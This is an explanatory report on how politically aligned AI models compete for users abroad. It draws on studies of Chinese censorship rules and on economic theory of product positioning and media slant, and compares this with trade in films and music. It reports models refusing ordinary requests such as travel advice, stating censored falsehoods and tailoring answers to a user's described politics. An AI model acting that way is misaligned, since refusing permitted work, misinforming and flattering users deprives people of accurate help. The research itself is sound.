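# Market competition among politically aligned AI models and its effect on global values

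## Politically aligned models and the two questions about them

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek, answer political questions differently depending on who built them and for whom. A politically aligned model is one whose makers or operators have shaped its political answers to fit the requirements or outlook of a state, party, company or audience. The model is state-aligned if this shaping results from a government's law, funding or instruction.

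In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. One question was about Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate who had called for an end to single-party rule and whom the Chinese government imprisoned. One model developed in China described him as "a Japanese scientist known for his contributions to nuclear weapons technology". GPT-4o, from the American company OpenAI, declined none of the 145 questions. Political alignment can also affect answers about subjects other than China. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from CEIAS, a research institute in Bratislava, gives an example from Kimi K2.5, a model made by the Beijing company Moonshot AI. When the institute's researcher asked it how Australia views the international order, the answer began with Australia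 but had moved on to the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party by its second sentence.

Models like these now compete for users far from the governments whose rules shaped them, which raises two questions. The first is whether state-aligned models can win and keep users abroad. The second is whether the competition makes the values that models express more alike over time (convergence) or less alike (fragmentation). The answers depend on each other, because a state-aligned model does little to divide the world's information if nobody abroad uses it or if it drops its politics to please foreign customers. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) describes both convergence and fragmentation as real possibilities. A few general-purpose systems could give people of different politics a common stock of knowledge, or each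 political group could settle on its own model.

### Where a model's political behaviour comes from

A developer first trains a model to predict what comes next in a very large collection of text, so material missing from the text can also be missing from what the model learns. Pan and Xu point out that decades of censorship have removed much material on protests from the Chinese-language internet, so the state can influence a model without instructing its developer. To see how much censored training text explains models' refusals to answer, they asked the same questions in English and in Chinese. Nearly every model refused more often in Chinese, but the gap between the two languages was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and non-Chinese models. This suggests that training text is not the full explanation. However, a model can apply what it learned in one language when answering in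 another, which limits what the comparison can show, and Pan and Xu do not make a causal claim.

Next, in post-training, the developer uses example answers and ratings of the model's output to teach it how to answer and what to refuse. Rozado (2024), in *The political preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 chat models, and most of the tests placed most of the models left of centre. Five models that had not yet been post-trained answered too incoherently to show whether post-training caused this lean. But Rozado showed that further training on a modest amount of politically slanted text could move a model to a chosen position on the political spectrum.

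The third influence is the system prompt, a block of hidden instructions that the company running a service places before the user's first message. In *LLMs are ideological chameleons*, Soares, Almeida and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models system prompts that briefly described the user as belonging to the Brazilian left or the Brazilian right, then asked for the models' views on 56 pairs of opposed political statements. All 21 shifted towards the described user's politics without any retraining.

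Last, a service can add filters, which are separate programs that check questions going into the model or answers coming out. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, by Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, examines the data that passed between a browser and five Chinese chat services in March 2025. When the researchers asked Alibaba's Qwen who leads China, the model answered that Xi Jinping does. That text reached the user's computer, but the screen showed only a content security warning. The five services blocked questions on arrival, after a web search, or partway through the reply. Blocking on arrival was very consistent across repeated trials, but blocking of replies was erratic. Of 349 cases in which a service cut off a reply to a given question, only 29 recurred in all five trials. The wording of a reply changes from one run to the next,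 so a filter on replies checks different text each time.

These layers separate when someone downloads an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters (its weights) anyone can obtain, run and alter within the limits of the licence. The download carries the effects of training text and post-training, because these are stored in the weights. The hidden instructions and filters normally stay on the company's servers, and whoever hosts the downloaded copy can add their own. CEIAS cites a study that found censorship in copies of DeepSeek-R1 running locally, separate from DeepSeek's own website. Ito and Takaguchi (2025), in *Exporting Ideologies via AI?*, also tested derivative models, which other companies make by further training someone else's open-weight model. They put 300 politically sensitive questions to 25 open-weight models. Chinese models refused or hedged on 40.7% of them,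 four Japanese derivatives of Qwen on 11.7% and Western models on 5.8%. The count includes stock phrases such as "As an AI language model", which need not be political, and four derivatives is a small sample. Still, some of the original alignment seems to survive both the download and the retraining, though in a much weaker form.

Two people can therefore test "the same model" correctly and get different results. A test through a company's own app measures all four layers, while a test of the downloaded weights measures the first two plus whatever the tester has added. CEIAS accessed its models through OpenRouter, a service that forwards questions to models hosted by many providers, and warns that the same prompt can produce a different answer if the model is accessed another way.

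### Alignment required by law: China's rules

China is the clearest case of a state requiring political alignment by law. Seven central government bodies, including the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires providers and users of these services to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", an official list that includes prosperity, harmony and patriotism. It also prohibits content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Under the measures, a provider that finds illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model (for instance, by retraining it) and report to the authorities.

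The law contains no figures. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, supplied them in February 2024 in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The successor standard, GB/T 45654-2025, published as the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), came into force on 1 November 2025 and keeps the same pass marks. Alibaba's cloud division, Baidu and DeepSeek, which are subject to the tests, were among the organisations that drafted it. The standard lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of core socialist values and nine are forms of discrimination; the rest concern commercial wrongs, the rights of individuals, and reliability in sensitive uses such as medicine. Providers build three banks of questions and test the model on a sample from each.

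| Test | Size of question bank | Questions drawn | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers | At least 2,000, covering all 31 risks | At least 1,000 | At least 90% of answers free of every risk |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500, on core values and discrimination | At least 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should not refuse | At least 500, including China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs" | At least 300 | At most 5% refused |

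The easiest way for a developer to satisfy a censor would be to have the model refuse to answer whenever politics comes up, but the 5% ceiling in the last row rules that out. The model has to discuss China's political system and history, and do so acceptably. Under a definition in a note, the 90% mark applies to the model's own output before any other processing, so on a plain reading a company cannot pass by adding filters to an unaligned model. The standard therefore pushes developers to build political alignment into the weights, where it stays with the model when it is distributed.

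Providers are also expected to use filters, and to keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords that they update at least weekly. Filters normally stay with the service, but for models that run on a phone or other device, GB/T 45654-2025 calls for a keyword filter on the device itself.

How strict these requirements are in practice is harder to judge. The TC260 document allows providers to carry out the assessment themselves, and CEIAS thinks companies probably also write the supposedly harmless questions, so a model could pass while still refusing many ordinary questions that touch on sensitive subjects. In August 2024, a state standards institute and Fudan University released a practice set of 2,100 questions, which gives outsiders some idea of the content. Ito and Takaguchi found 700 questions on core socialist values in it, but none that named Xi Jinping or Mao Zedong and none about the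 Tiananmen Square crackdown, so a model trained on that set alone would be unprepared for the most sensitive subjects.

Companies have other reasons to be careful. The CAC ran an enforcement campaign from April to July 2025 and, in a statement quoted by Pan and Xu, said that companies including 360 had improved their blocking of politically sensitive content. Companies also risk a fall in their share price. Ito and Takaguchi report that iFlytek's shares fell by nearly 10% in October 2023 when its model generated text calling Mao "narrow-minded".

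In China, services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file with the regulator before launch. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Fangda Partners, describe a "dual filing" in *Cybersecurity 2026*, one for the algorithm and one for the generative service. An app that only calls on a model already on file needs a lighter registration with the local office. The Cyberspace Administration of China's notice of newly filed services, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), reports totals of 1,245 services on file and 955 apps or functions registered by 31 October 2026. Both figures have more than doubled since November 2025, when CEIAS put them at 611 and 306.

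The rules do not cover all Chinese AI. Article 2 of the Interim Measures covers services offered to the public in mainland China, and exempts companies and research institutions that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public. A foreign company that serves mainland users must follow the rules, and the regulator can have its service blocked if it does not. A Chinese company that serves only foreigners appears to be exempt. Pan and Xu write that every model originating in China needs approval before release, which is broader than the text of Article 2. If the narrower reading is right, no content rule in the Measures requires a Chinese developer to give foreign users the same politics it must give mainland users. But foreign users still get those politics when the developer trains one set of weights for both groups.

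### Degrees of political alignment

A legal mandate like China's is one end of a range, and few governments go that far. A government can also attach political conditions to the models it buys, as an American executive order of July 2025 did for federal agencies. A company can also choose a political position for itself. Elon Musk's xAI designed its model Grok as an "anti-woke" alternative to its rivals, according to the early 2024 Axios article *AI's next fight is over whose values it should hold*. According to the same article, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was open to adjusting answers for different countries or users and was ready to stay out of a market only in extreme cases. Commercial motives are enough to lead a company to align a model with its audience.

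A model may lean politically without its developer having chosen that lean. The left-of-centre results that Rozado reported do not show that any developer intended them. Even a strict mandate leaves developers some choice. In the CEIAS tests, Alibaba's Qwen and Zhipu's GLM switched to official Chinese messaging much less often than Kimi and DeepSeek did, though the same law applies to all four developers. Knowing which government regulates a model's developer is therefore only a rough guide to the model's answers.

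### Three places where fragmentation can appear

The most familiar kind of fragmentation is between models, as when supporters of opposing parties use chatbots with different politics. But the same model can also answer differently in different languages. On the ten most sensitive topics in the CEIAS tests, official Chinese framing took over a substantial part of the answer 24% of the time in English and 59% of the time in Mandarin. Qwen scored about 14% in both languages, so a wide gap is not inevitable. Another AI model did the scoring, and each question ran only once per model and language, so the size of the gap is less certain than its direction.

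One model can also give different answers to different users. In the Brazilian experiment, describing the user as left-wing or right-wing often changed a model's answers by more than the 21 models differed from one another when given no information about the user. A researcher who compared the models in the usual way, without describing a user, would have missed most of the variation that Soares and colleagues found.

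Reducing political fragmentation among models can increase it among users. Törnberg and colleagues suggest that a model which tailors its answers to each user's politics could ease the pressure for rival partisan models, because everyone would find the same product agreeable. The market would look united if we counted only its models, but its users would be reading different things. Fragmentation and convergence are also trends, so a single round of testing cannot show whether the gaps it finds are growing or shrinking, however large they are.

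In these tests, a model's "values" are shorthand for a pattern in its answers under a particular wording, language and set of instructions. The values people hold need separate evidence, because someone may use a Chinese model every day to write code and never ask it about Taiwan, or may recognise an official line and discount it. Pan and Xu worry most about people who know little about the subject and do not realise that anything is missing, since a censored answer often appears as an apology or a confident error rather than a blocked page. DeepSeek even refused to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao. Pan and Xu did not measure whether such answers change anyone's mind.

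## What economic theory predicts about competing on values

A company that sells an AI model abroad has to decide whose politics the model's answers should fit. Since the 1920s, economists have studied a similar problem, which is how a firm should position its product when customers want different things. In their models, firms can end up offering similar products or different ones, depending on whether they compete on price, how much customers care about a mismatch, and whether any customers compare products before choosing.

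### Two sellers on a line

Hotelling (1929), in *Stability in Competition*, analysed two sellers on a straight line with customers spread evenly along it. Each customer buys from the seller with the lower total cost, which is the price plus the cost of the trip. The line can also represent a feature of a product, such as the political outlook of a newspaper or an AI model. The cost of the trip then represents how much a customer dislikes a product that does not match their outlook.

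Suppose first that neither seller can change its price and the line runs from 0 to 100. With sellers at 20 and 80, each gets half the customers. If the first seller moves to 70, it gets everyone up to 75. The second can then jump to 69 and take nearly 70% of the market. The sellers stop moving only when both reach 50, where either would lose customers by moving away. Customers as a group would prefer sellers at 25 and 75, which would cut the average trip from 25 to 12.5. Hotelling believed sellers who also chose their prices would cluster in the same way. The reference entry *Hotelling's Law* quotes his complaint about an "undue tendency for competitors to imitate each other".

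The pull towards the centre weakens when more firms enter. With three firms at fixed prices, no arrangement is stable, because the outer two move inwards and take customers from the middle one until it moves to the other side of a neighbour. With four, two settle at 25 and two at 75 on a scale from 0 to 100. By this reasoning, four AI developers charging the same price could form two political camps without any of them intending it.

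*On Hotelling's "Stability in Competition"* (d'Aspremont, Gabszewicz and Thisse, 1979) showed that Hotelling's argument fails once the sellers set prices. When they stand close together, a small price cut wins the whole market, including the customers on the rival's far side, so the rival has to cut too. But prices near zero are not stable either, because a seller earning nothing can raise its price and still keep its nearest customers. If the sellers stand at equal distances from the centre, stable prices exist only when each is in the outer quarter of the line on its own side. *Equilibrium in Hotelling's Model of Spatial Competition* (Pitchik and Osborne, 1987) notes that William Vickrey had found the same problem independently in 1964.

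To get a model with stable prices wherever the sellers stand, d'Aspremont and colleagues let the cost of a trip rise with the square of the distance. Sellers then move as far apart as they can. On a line of length 1, with a travel cost equal to the distance squared, sellers at the two ends each charge 1 and earn 0.50. If one of them moves a quarter of the way along the line, its share of customers rises from 50% to 54%, but tougher price competition cuts its price to 0.81 and its profit to 0.44. If both stand in the middle, they both charge and earn nothing. In this model, the higher price a seller can charge by staying away from its rival is worth more than the customers it would gain by moving closer. *Product differences and prices*, by the same three economists, later showed that no example in Hotelling's framework has both stable prices everywhere and a tendency for sellers to cluster.

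But products differ in more than one way. Irmen and Thisse found in *Competition in Multi-characteristics Spaces* that when one feature matters enough to customers, firms differ as much as possible on that feature and as little as possible on all the others. An AI developer that can distinguish itself by its strength in coding, for example, therefore has little reason to distinguish itself by its politics as well. If customers care most about politics, developers would instead differ on politics and be similar in coding.

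Free chatbots resemble Hotelling's fixed-price case, which favours convergence. Models that software developers pay for by the amount of text processed compete hard on price, which favours separation, though not necessarily on values. The law may prevent a state-aligned model's developer from changing its position on the line. If that model is fixed at 80, a rival with the same fixed price does best just below 80, where it takes almost 80% of the market. If the two compete on price, the rival does best at the opposite end of the line.

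### Audiences that like to have their views confirmed

Hotelling's model deals with customers' tastes, but information can also be right or wrong. *The Market for News* (Mullainathan and Shleifer, 2005) adapts the model to newspapers that slant their reports by choosing which true facts to include. For example, when unemployment rises from 6.1% to 6.3%, one paper can report growing fears of recession and leave out the earlier rate, while another can report an imminent turnaround and leave out the current rate.

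Readers in the model dislike slant, because it takes effort to see through, but they also dislike news that contradicts what they believe. Let c be the strength of the first dislike and a the strength of the second. The slant that pleases a reader most is

slant = a / (a + c) × (belief − data)

If a and c are equal, the ideal report lies halfway between the facts and the reader's belief. If a is zero, readers want only accuracy, and they get it whether the market has one newspaper or two.

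When all readers share a belief, adding a second newspaper changes only the price. Both papers print the report that pleases readers most, the same slanted report a monopolist would print. Mullainathan and Shleifer give foreign affairs as a likely case, since most people in a country may hold similar views of Russia, China or France. If AI users resemble these readers, adding more models to a national market will not correct a belief about a foreign country that nearly everyone in that market holds.

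When readers differ, competition makes slant worse. If readers' beliefs are spread evenly from −1 to +1, a single newspaper aims at 0, the average. Two competing papers aim at −1.5 and +1.5, beyond even their most extreme readers, because being further apart lets them charge more. If opinions are so spread out that readers in the centre would stop buying, the papers stay closer together. An owner of both papers would also give them different slants, but would not go past the most extreme readers, because the two papers would not be competing. By analogy, a company whose single model adapts to left-wing and right-wing users has less reason to exaggerate than two companies with rival partisan models.

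Mullainathan and Shleifer also doubted that more Western news would moderate opinion in the Arab world. They expected it to attract viewers who already sympathized with it, and thought al-Jazeera might take more extreme positions to set itself apart. An exported AI model could likewise push its local rivals toward more extreme positions.

A careful reader of both newspapers can put together the full set of facts, because each prints what the other leaves out. This works only if neither newspaper invents anything. Chinese models often refuse to answer or omit facts, and a user can fill those gaps by asking a second model. But when a model confidently states a falsehood, like the one about Liu Xiaobo, the user has to work out which model is wrong.

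In this economic model, slant comes from demand, which economists can check against real newspapers. *What Drives Media Slant* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) measures newspapers' slant by comparing their language with that of Republicans and Democrats in Congress. A censorship rule instead acts on supply. It can hold an AI model at a position that its foreign users dislike, and the AI model then needs some other advantage to sell.

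### How large an advantage a state-aligned model needs

An illustrative calculation shows how quality, price and politics trade off. The numbers are invented. Suppose that a user's benefit from a model is

utility = quality − price − s × t × d

where s is the share of the person's use that touches politics, t is how strongly they dislike a mismatch, and d is the distance between the model's values and their own. A state-aligned model at distance 0.8 competes with a model at distance 0.2. The state-aligned model leads by 1.0 on quality minus price, and t is 5. Its overall lead is then 1.0 − s × 5 × (0.8 − 0.2), or 1 − 3s.

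Two people with the same s may still choose differently for reasons outside the formula. Economists often account for this with the logit rule, which converts an AI model's lead in utility over its rival into its probability of being chosen: share = 1 / (1 + e^−lead). When the lead is zero, each model has a 50% chance of being chosen.

| Share of use that touches politics (s) | Lead of the state-aligned model | Its market share |
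|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 73% |
| 0.05 | 0.85 | 70% |
| 1/3 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.6 | −0.80 | 31% |
| 1 | −2.00 | 12% |

A programmer who rarely asks about politics will probably take the better or cheaper model even if its values are far from their own, but a journalist or history teacher probably will not. The tie at one third depends on the size of the technical lead. If the rival catches up completely, the state-aligned model's share falls to 46% among the programmers and 14% among the journalists.

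A model can therefore have a large share of users but a smaller share of political use. Suppose that 90% of users have s = 0.05, 10% have s = 0.6, and everyone uses AI equally often. The state-aligned model gets 66% of users but only 48% of political use, because the people who ask the most political questions are the most likely to avoid it.

### When a local version pays

The developer could instead close the gap by adapting the model to the local market. Localization has a fixed cost, for local data, further training and testing, that is roughly the same for a million users as for ten thousand. It pays when the market is larger than

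break-even market size = fixed cost / (yearly profit per user × gain in market share)

In the same illustration, suppose a local version reduces the state-aligned model's distance from 0.8 to 0.2, the rival does not respond, and each user brings in a profit of $10 a year. The developer wants to recover the cost of the local version within a year. With the mismatch gone, the model's share rises to 73% in both kinds of market, a gain of 42 percentage points where s is 0.6 but only 3 points where s is 0.05.

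| Fixed cost of the local version | Break-even size where s = 0.05 | Break-even size where s = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 6.6 million users | 475,000 users |
| $100,000 | 330,000 users | 24,000 users |

Developers build separate versions for large markets and offer small ones the default, which carries values built in for someone else. But even a country with several million users may never bring in enough revenue to cover the cost of a political adaptation if people there use AI mainly to write code.

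Open weights lower the cost and change who pays it. The original developer has already paid for the expensive initial training, so a local company pays only for fine-tuning, as in the second row of the table. Because the local company starts with no users, every user is a gain, and it may break even in a still smaller market. A ministry or university might pay for the fine-tuning without expecting a profit. Whoever pays also chooses the values, so the developer's home government can lose control of the model's politics just as the model spreads.

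The theory so far assumes that adaptation is complete, but some of the original alignment can survive retraining, as it seems to have done in the Japanese derivatives of Qwen. Adaptation can also be shallow and very cheap, since a system prompt requires no training. Even small markets may therefore get models that have a local tone but keep their foreign default values.

### Biased advisers who compete

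Even if every available model serves someone else's interests, a user might still get good advice by consulting several competing models. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) analyzes when this happens. In the paper's game, each provider first commits to a way of answering, as a company does when it releases a model. The user learns how the models behave, consults them and then acts. Providers care about what the user does, such as which drug a doctor prescribes, and choose their way of answering to influence it.

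The main condition is that some weighted average of the providers' preferences, with no negative weights, comes within a small error ε of the user's own. If each set of preferences is a point on a map, the user's point has to lie inside or very near the convex hull of the providers' points, which is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. No single provider's preferences have to be close to the user's. In the medical case, each drug company's model favours good treatment plus the company's own product. When all the companies take part, the favouritism cancels out in the average.

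In a courtroom example from the paper, a judge hears a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, and two numbers describe each person's preferences. The first is how much they prefer conviction to acquittal if the defendant is guilty, and the second is how much they prefer it if the defendant is innocent. The prosecutor is at (2, 1) and wants a conviction either way. The defence lawyer is at (−1, −2) and always wants an acquittal. The midpoint between them is (0.5, −0.5), which favours convicting the guilty and acquitting the innocent. The judge is at (1, −1), which is the same preference at twice the strength, and the difference in strength does not affect the result.

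Under the theorem, the user does at most 2ε worse than she would with a perfectly aligned model in any Nash equilibrium, meaning any situation in which no provider can gain by changing only its own behaviour. Any provider could switch to answering exactly as a perfectly aligned model would. In equilibrium no provider gains from this switch, so the weighted average of their gains is at most zero. The user's own gain from the switch is within 2ε of that average, so it is at most 2ε. The proof also requires the outcome to be the same whichever provider switches, which holds if the switch would show her the best action.

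This works only if the providers respond to each other. Suppose the defendant is guilty with probability two thirds, and each lawyer acts as if the other did not exist. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defence lawyer calls every innocent defendant innocent, and half of the guilty ones too, which leaves just enough doubt that the judge acquits whenever he says "innocent". The judge averages 5/3 points out of a possible 2, the same as she would get by convicting everyone without listening. Once the prosecutor takes the defence's tactic into account, he can double his expected score by revealing the truth.

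The guarantee disappears if all the advisers are biased in the same direction. If a second prosecutor at (1, 2) replaces the defence lawyer, every average of (2, 1) and (1, 2) has two positive numbers and so favours convicting the innocent. Likewise, if all the models on sale favour the same government, adding more of them does not help.

The benefit of competition also disappears if nobody compares models. Collina and colleagues prove the same 2ε bound for a user who tests all the models and then uses only the best one. But someone who uses whatever model came with their phone gives no provider a reason to improve.

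Collina and colleagues checked the main condition by comparing individual Americans' answers to opinion survey questions with those of nine language models. The best weighted combination of models matched people more closely than the best single model did. This is encouraging about American opinion, but it does not test subjects on which a government dictates the answer. They acknowledge that real companies may not find the equilibrium of such a complicated game, and that real users may not draw the right conclusions from what they hear.

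The first paper's model has a single user. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026), by four of the same five authors, extends the analysis to many users who disagree. If providers can give each user a separate version, a similar guarantee holds for everyone. If each provider must offer one version to all, as with open weights, the guarantee can fail badly. In the paper's example, each provider wants to inform one user but cares more about keeping the other uninformed. A single version informs both or neither, so both providers reveal nothing. A Chinese developer faces a similar choice if it trains one set of weights for mainland and foreign users, since it cannot inform foreigners about the Tiananmen crackdown without also informing mainland users. Outsiders could get around this constraint by fine-tuning the weights, which the paper's model does not consider.

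These results look more hopeful than those in *The Market for News*, mostly because Collina and colleagues assume a user who wants to make a good decision, while Mullainathan and Shleifer assume a reader who partly wants to hear that he was right. An AI model that perfectly serves the second kind of person will slant its answers. Personalization could then satisfy every user while leaving them further apart in their views.

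### Predictions, and the assumptions most likely to fail

| Prediction | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|
| State-aligned models do better abroad in coding and other technical work than in news, teaching or government | Similar shares in every kind of use, at similar quality and price |
| Rival models slant the same way where a national audience agrees, and split where it is divided | Competitors that correct a shared national belief, or that converge on divisive issues |
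| Large markets get local versions and small ones take the default, with open weights bringing smaller markets into reach | No relation between the size of a market and the number of local versions |
| People who compare models get more complete answers on political subjects | Models that all leave out the same facts |

All of this assumes that firms choose their positions, whereas in the simulation by Törnberg and colleagues, user feedback shifts the models' positions. A more serious weakness is that people seldom see a model's values before choosing it. Newspaper readers see a paper's politics on the front page every day, but chatbot users may not notice a model's politics until they ask about a subject that reveals them. If users in the illustration notice only a quarter of the difference in values, the state-aligned model's share among people with s = 0.6 rises from 31% to 63%, even though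 its answers are the same.

The buyer is also often a software developer, not the person who reads the answers. A company choosing a model for its customer service app compares price, speed and accuracy, and may ignore politics. If every buyer chose this way, the state-aligned model would take 73% of the market, even if their apps' users asked about politics most of the time. Complaints from those users could reduce that share, but only if they notice the slant and can tell that it comes from the model.

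## Evidence from trade in films, music and news

Countries have traded films, songs and news for far longer than they have traded AI models. Decades of records show which cultural products sell abroad and offer some evidence on whether this trade makes people's values more alike.

### The cultural discount and the home market

In 1983, American programmes made up 77% of the television hours exported to Latin America, 70% of those to Canada and 44% of those to Western Europe, according to figures cited in Hoskins and Mirus's 1988 paper *Reasons for the US dominance of the international trade in television programmes*. The Eastern Bloc was the only region where another exporter was ahead.

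Hoskins and Mirus explained this with the cultural discount, the appeal a cultural product loses with an audience from a different background. Foreign viewers may miss the jokes or find the characters' behaviour hard to relate to. The discount applies to every exporter, but it harms those with large home markets least, because a programme costs the same to make however many people watch it.

Suppose a programme can earn 100 in a large country and 10 in a small one, but loses 30% of its value when sold abroad. A programme from the large country earns 100 at home and 7 abroad, for a total of 107. An equally good programme from the small country earns 10 at home and 70 abroad, for a total of 80. The large country's producer can therefore afford to spend a third more and make a better programme, which wins viewers in both countries. If programmes lost no value abroad, both producers would earn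 110, and the size of their home markets would not matter.

The theory also holds that because the American audience is very diverse, producers who want to reach all of it make culturally "neutral" programmes, which lose less of their appeal abroad (summarised in Mast, de Ruiter and Kuppens, 2017).

China's large home market does not guarantee exports. The animated film *Ne Zha 2* took more than $2 billion in 2025, nearly all of it in mainland China. Chinese AI developers also sell to a huge home audience, but China's content rules push them towards answers that one authority will accept, whereas American producers have a diverse audience and so a reason to make material that many groups will accept.

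### Half a century of pop charts

In *Pop Internationalism*, Ferreira and Waldfogel (2010) looked for the same dominance in music. They collected about 1.2 million entries from the pop charts of 22 countries between 1960 and 2007 and identified the nationality of nearly every artist. Charts give ranks, not sales, so they assumed that the number five song sold a fifth as much as the number one.

American artists had 48% of the international trade in music from 2003 to 2007, when the United States had 39% of the 22 countries' combined GDP. The American share of the trade was therefore only about 1.2 times its share of GDP, compared with 3.2 times for Sweden.

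The share of music that people bought from their own country's artists fell from the early 1960s until the mid-1980s, when it was below 50%, but had risen to almost 70% by 2007. Someone looking at the charts in 1985, before this rise, could reasonably have concluded that the world's tastes were converging.

To separate this preference for home artists from other influences, Ferreira and Waldfogel used a standard gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from the size of their economies and the distance between them. Trade in music was 0.42% lower for each 1% increase in distance, and more than twice as high between countries that shared a language. Distance still mattered after music went digital and delivery cost almost nothing, so its effect probably reflects differences in taste. With distance and language taken into account, people bought about 2.7 times as much domestic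 music as otherwise similar foreign music in the 1970s and 1980s, and about 20 times as much by 2007.

Three things changed while the home share was rising. The music channel MTV, which had broadcast a single version, began launching regional and national versions with local artists in 1987. The internet spread, and some governments made radio stations play a minimum share of domestic music. Ferreira and Waldfogel checked whether each change seemed to have an effect five years before it happened, which a real cause could not have. Only the radio quotas passed this test, and the estimate implies that a quota of 40%, like the one in France, raises the home share by about 80% of its starting level. French music also gained ground in Belgium after France introduced its quota, so the quota did not stop French music from selling abroad.

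The trend reversed again after 2006, when imported songs gained share of digital sales in every country studied except the United States, and American music's share grew. The trend in music thus changed direction twice in 50 years. AI models have been a mass product for only a few years, which is a reason for caution about drawing conclusions from their record.

An artist's nationality is also an imperfect guide to what the music is like. Ferreira and Waldfogel point out that a French band may play rock and roll and that Swedish exporters may sing in English. Music can therefore become more alike across countries even when local artists fill the charts. Counts of AI models by country have the same weakness, since a company can build a "national" model by retraining a foreign one.

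### Whether trade brings values closer

Similar countries trade more with each other. If two countries that trade a lot also share many values, the similarity may have come first.

*Bilateral Trade of Cultural Goods* (Disdier, Tai and colleagues, 2007) used customs data on books, newspapers, recorded music, art and other cultural goods from 1988 to 2004. Pairs of countries with 10% more cultural trade also had 3.2% more trade in everything else. When the economists followed the same pairs over time, which removes the effect of permanent similarities such as a shared history, the figure fell to between 1% and 1.5%. More than half of the original link therefore came from lasting features of the pair. Disdier and colleagues left open whether cultural trade brings tastes together or similar tastes lead to cultural trade.

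Disdier and colleagues' results on language are clearer. A shared language multiplied trade in books by 4.6 and trade in newspapers by 5.1, but had no detectable effect on trade in paintings and other visual art. Past trade also predicted current trade. They suggest that people who know a country's culture acquire a taste for more of it. If so, an exporter that arrives early would have a lasting advantage.

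Customs data in the same study show China's share of the world's cultural exports rising from under 1% in 1988 to 15.6% in 2004, almost level with the United States. But according to the study, these data record where a good was shipped from, and much of the increase probably came from China's growth as a manufacturer. UNESCO's film figures, which are based on the country that made the film, show the American share of exports rising from 39% in 1970 to 69% in 1999.

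Maystre, Olivier and colleagues (2013), in *Product-based cultural change*, measured values directly, with answers to the World Values Survey, which puts the same questions to people in many countries. They defined the cultural distance between two countries as the probability that a random person from one and a random person from the other give different answers:

distance = 1 − Σ (share giving answer k in country A × share giving answer k in country B)

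The economists averaged this distance over 30 questions. If 60% of people in both countries answer yes to a question and 40% answer no, the distance is 1 − (0.36 + 0.16) = 0.48, even though the split is the same in both countries. The economists therefore also accounted for how much people disagreed within each country.

The study covered 416 pairs of countries, surveyed around 1990 and again shortly after 2000. The average distance between the two countries' values fell by half a percentage point, to about 53%. The fall is small, but it equals roughly a quarter of the typical variation between pairs. Values moved closer together in the pairs whose trade grew more, and the estimate implies that doubling trade is associated with a fall of about 0.17 points. The link was stronger for differentiated goods, such as clothes, cars and films, than for goods such as raw materials.

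Following the same pair of countries over time still does not show that trade was the cause, because people whose values are converging may start to buy each other's products. *Product-Based Cultural Change* (Thoenig, Maystre and colleagues, 2009), an earlier version by the same four economists, tried to solve this by using two outside influences on trade. One was economic growth in other countries, which changes whom a pair can trade with. The other was free trade agreements with other countries, which put pressure on the pair to lower its own barriers. On this estimate, growing trade explained 67% of the convergence in values. Trade in raw materials and similar goods had no effect, and when trade between two countries fell, their values did not move apart again.

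The 67% figure depends on the assumption that growth and trade agreements elsewhere affect two countries' values only through the trade between them. That assumption might fail if, for example, a booming third country also sends its films to both. The published version reports the link between trade and values as a correlation and uses it to motivate a theory that companies selling in two countries design products for the outlooks both countries share.

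### Hollywood and the Chinese market

A film studio that sells in China has to satisfy the government as well as the audience. In 1994, China began to let foreign studios share in the ticket revenue of up to ten films a year. It raised the limit to 20 after joining the World Trade Organization in 2001, and to 34 under a 2012 agreement with the United States. The same agreement raised the studios' share of ticket revenue from 13% to 25%. Censors must approve each film, and since 2018 the film regulator has been part of the Communist Party's propaganda department.

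The Chinese government can also punish a studio for one film by refusing to admit its others. After Disney released *Kundun*, a film about the Dalai Lama, in 1997, its films had trouble entering China, and its chief executive later apologised to China's premier for the film.

Some changes reached only Chinese audiences. The version of *Bohemian Rhapsody* shown in China left out scenes about Freddie Mercury's sexuality and his illness with AIDS. The Chinese version of *Iron Man 3* had several extra minutes with Chinese actors.

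Other changes appeared in the versions shown worldwide. MGM digitally turned the Chinese invaders in its remake of *Red Dawn* into North Koreans, because potential distributors feared for their business in China. In 2015 Reuters reported, using emails that hackers had stolen from Sony, that the studio had dropped a scene from *Pixels* in which aliens blow a hole in the Great Wall. A Sony executive had recommended changing all versions of the film, reasoning that bloggers would compare a separate Chinese version with the original and the press would criticise the company.

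Editing a few scenes is cheap, so a separate cut for a market as large as China's should easily pay for itself. The Sony email points to a drawback, the embarrassment of being caught with two versions. That risk made a single worldwide version more attractive, so the political requirements of China, the importer, affected what people saw in the exporting country and in other countries where China has no authority.

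These cases became known through leaks, interviews and fans who compared versions. A script that a studio rejected at the start leaves little trace, so a list of known changes cannot show how common the practice was.

Hollywood later gained less from cooperating with China. Foreign films' share of Chinese ticket sales fell from just over half in 2012 to about 36% in 2019 and about 16% in 2023, as Chinese studios made more of the films that audiences wanted. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute, China said it would reduce its imports of American films.

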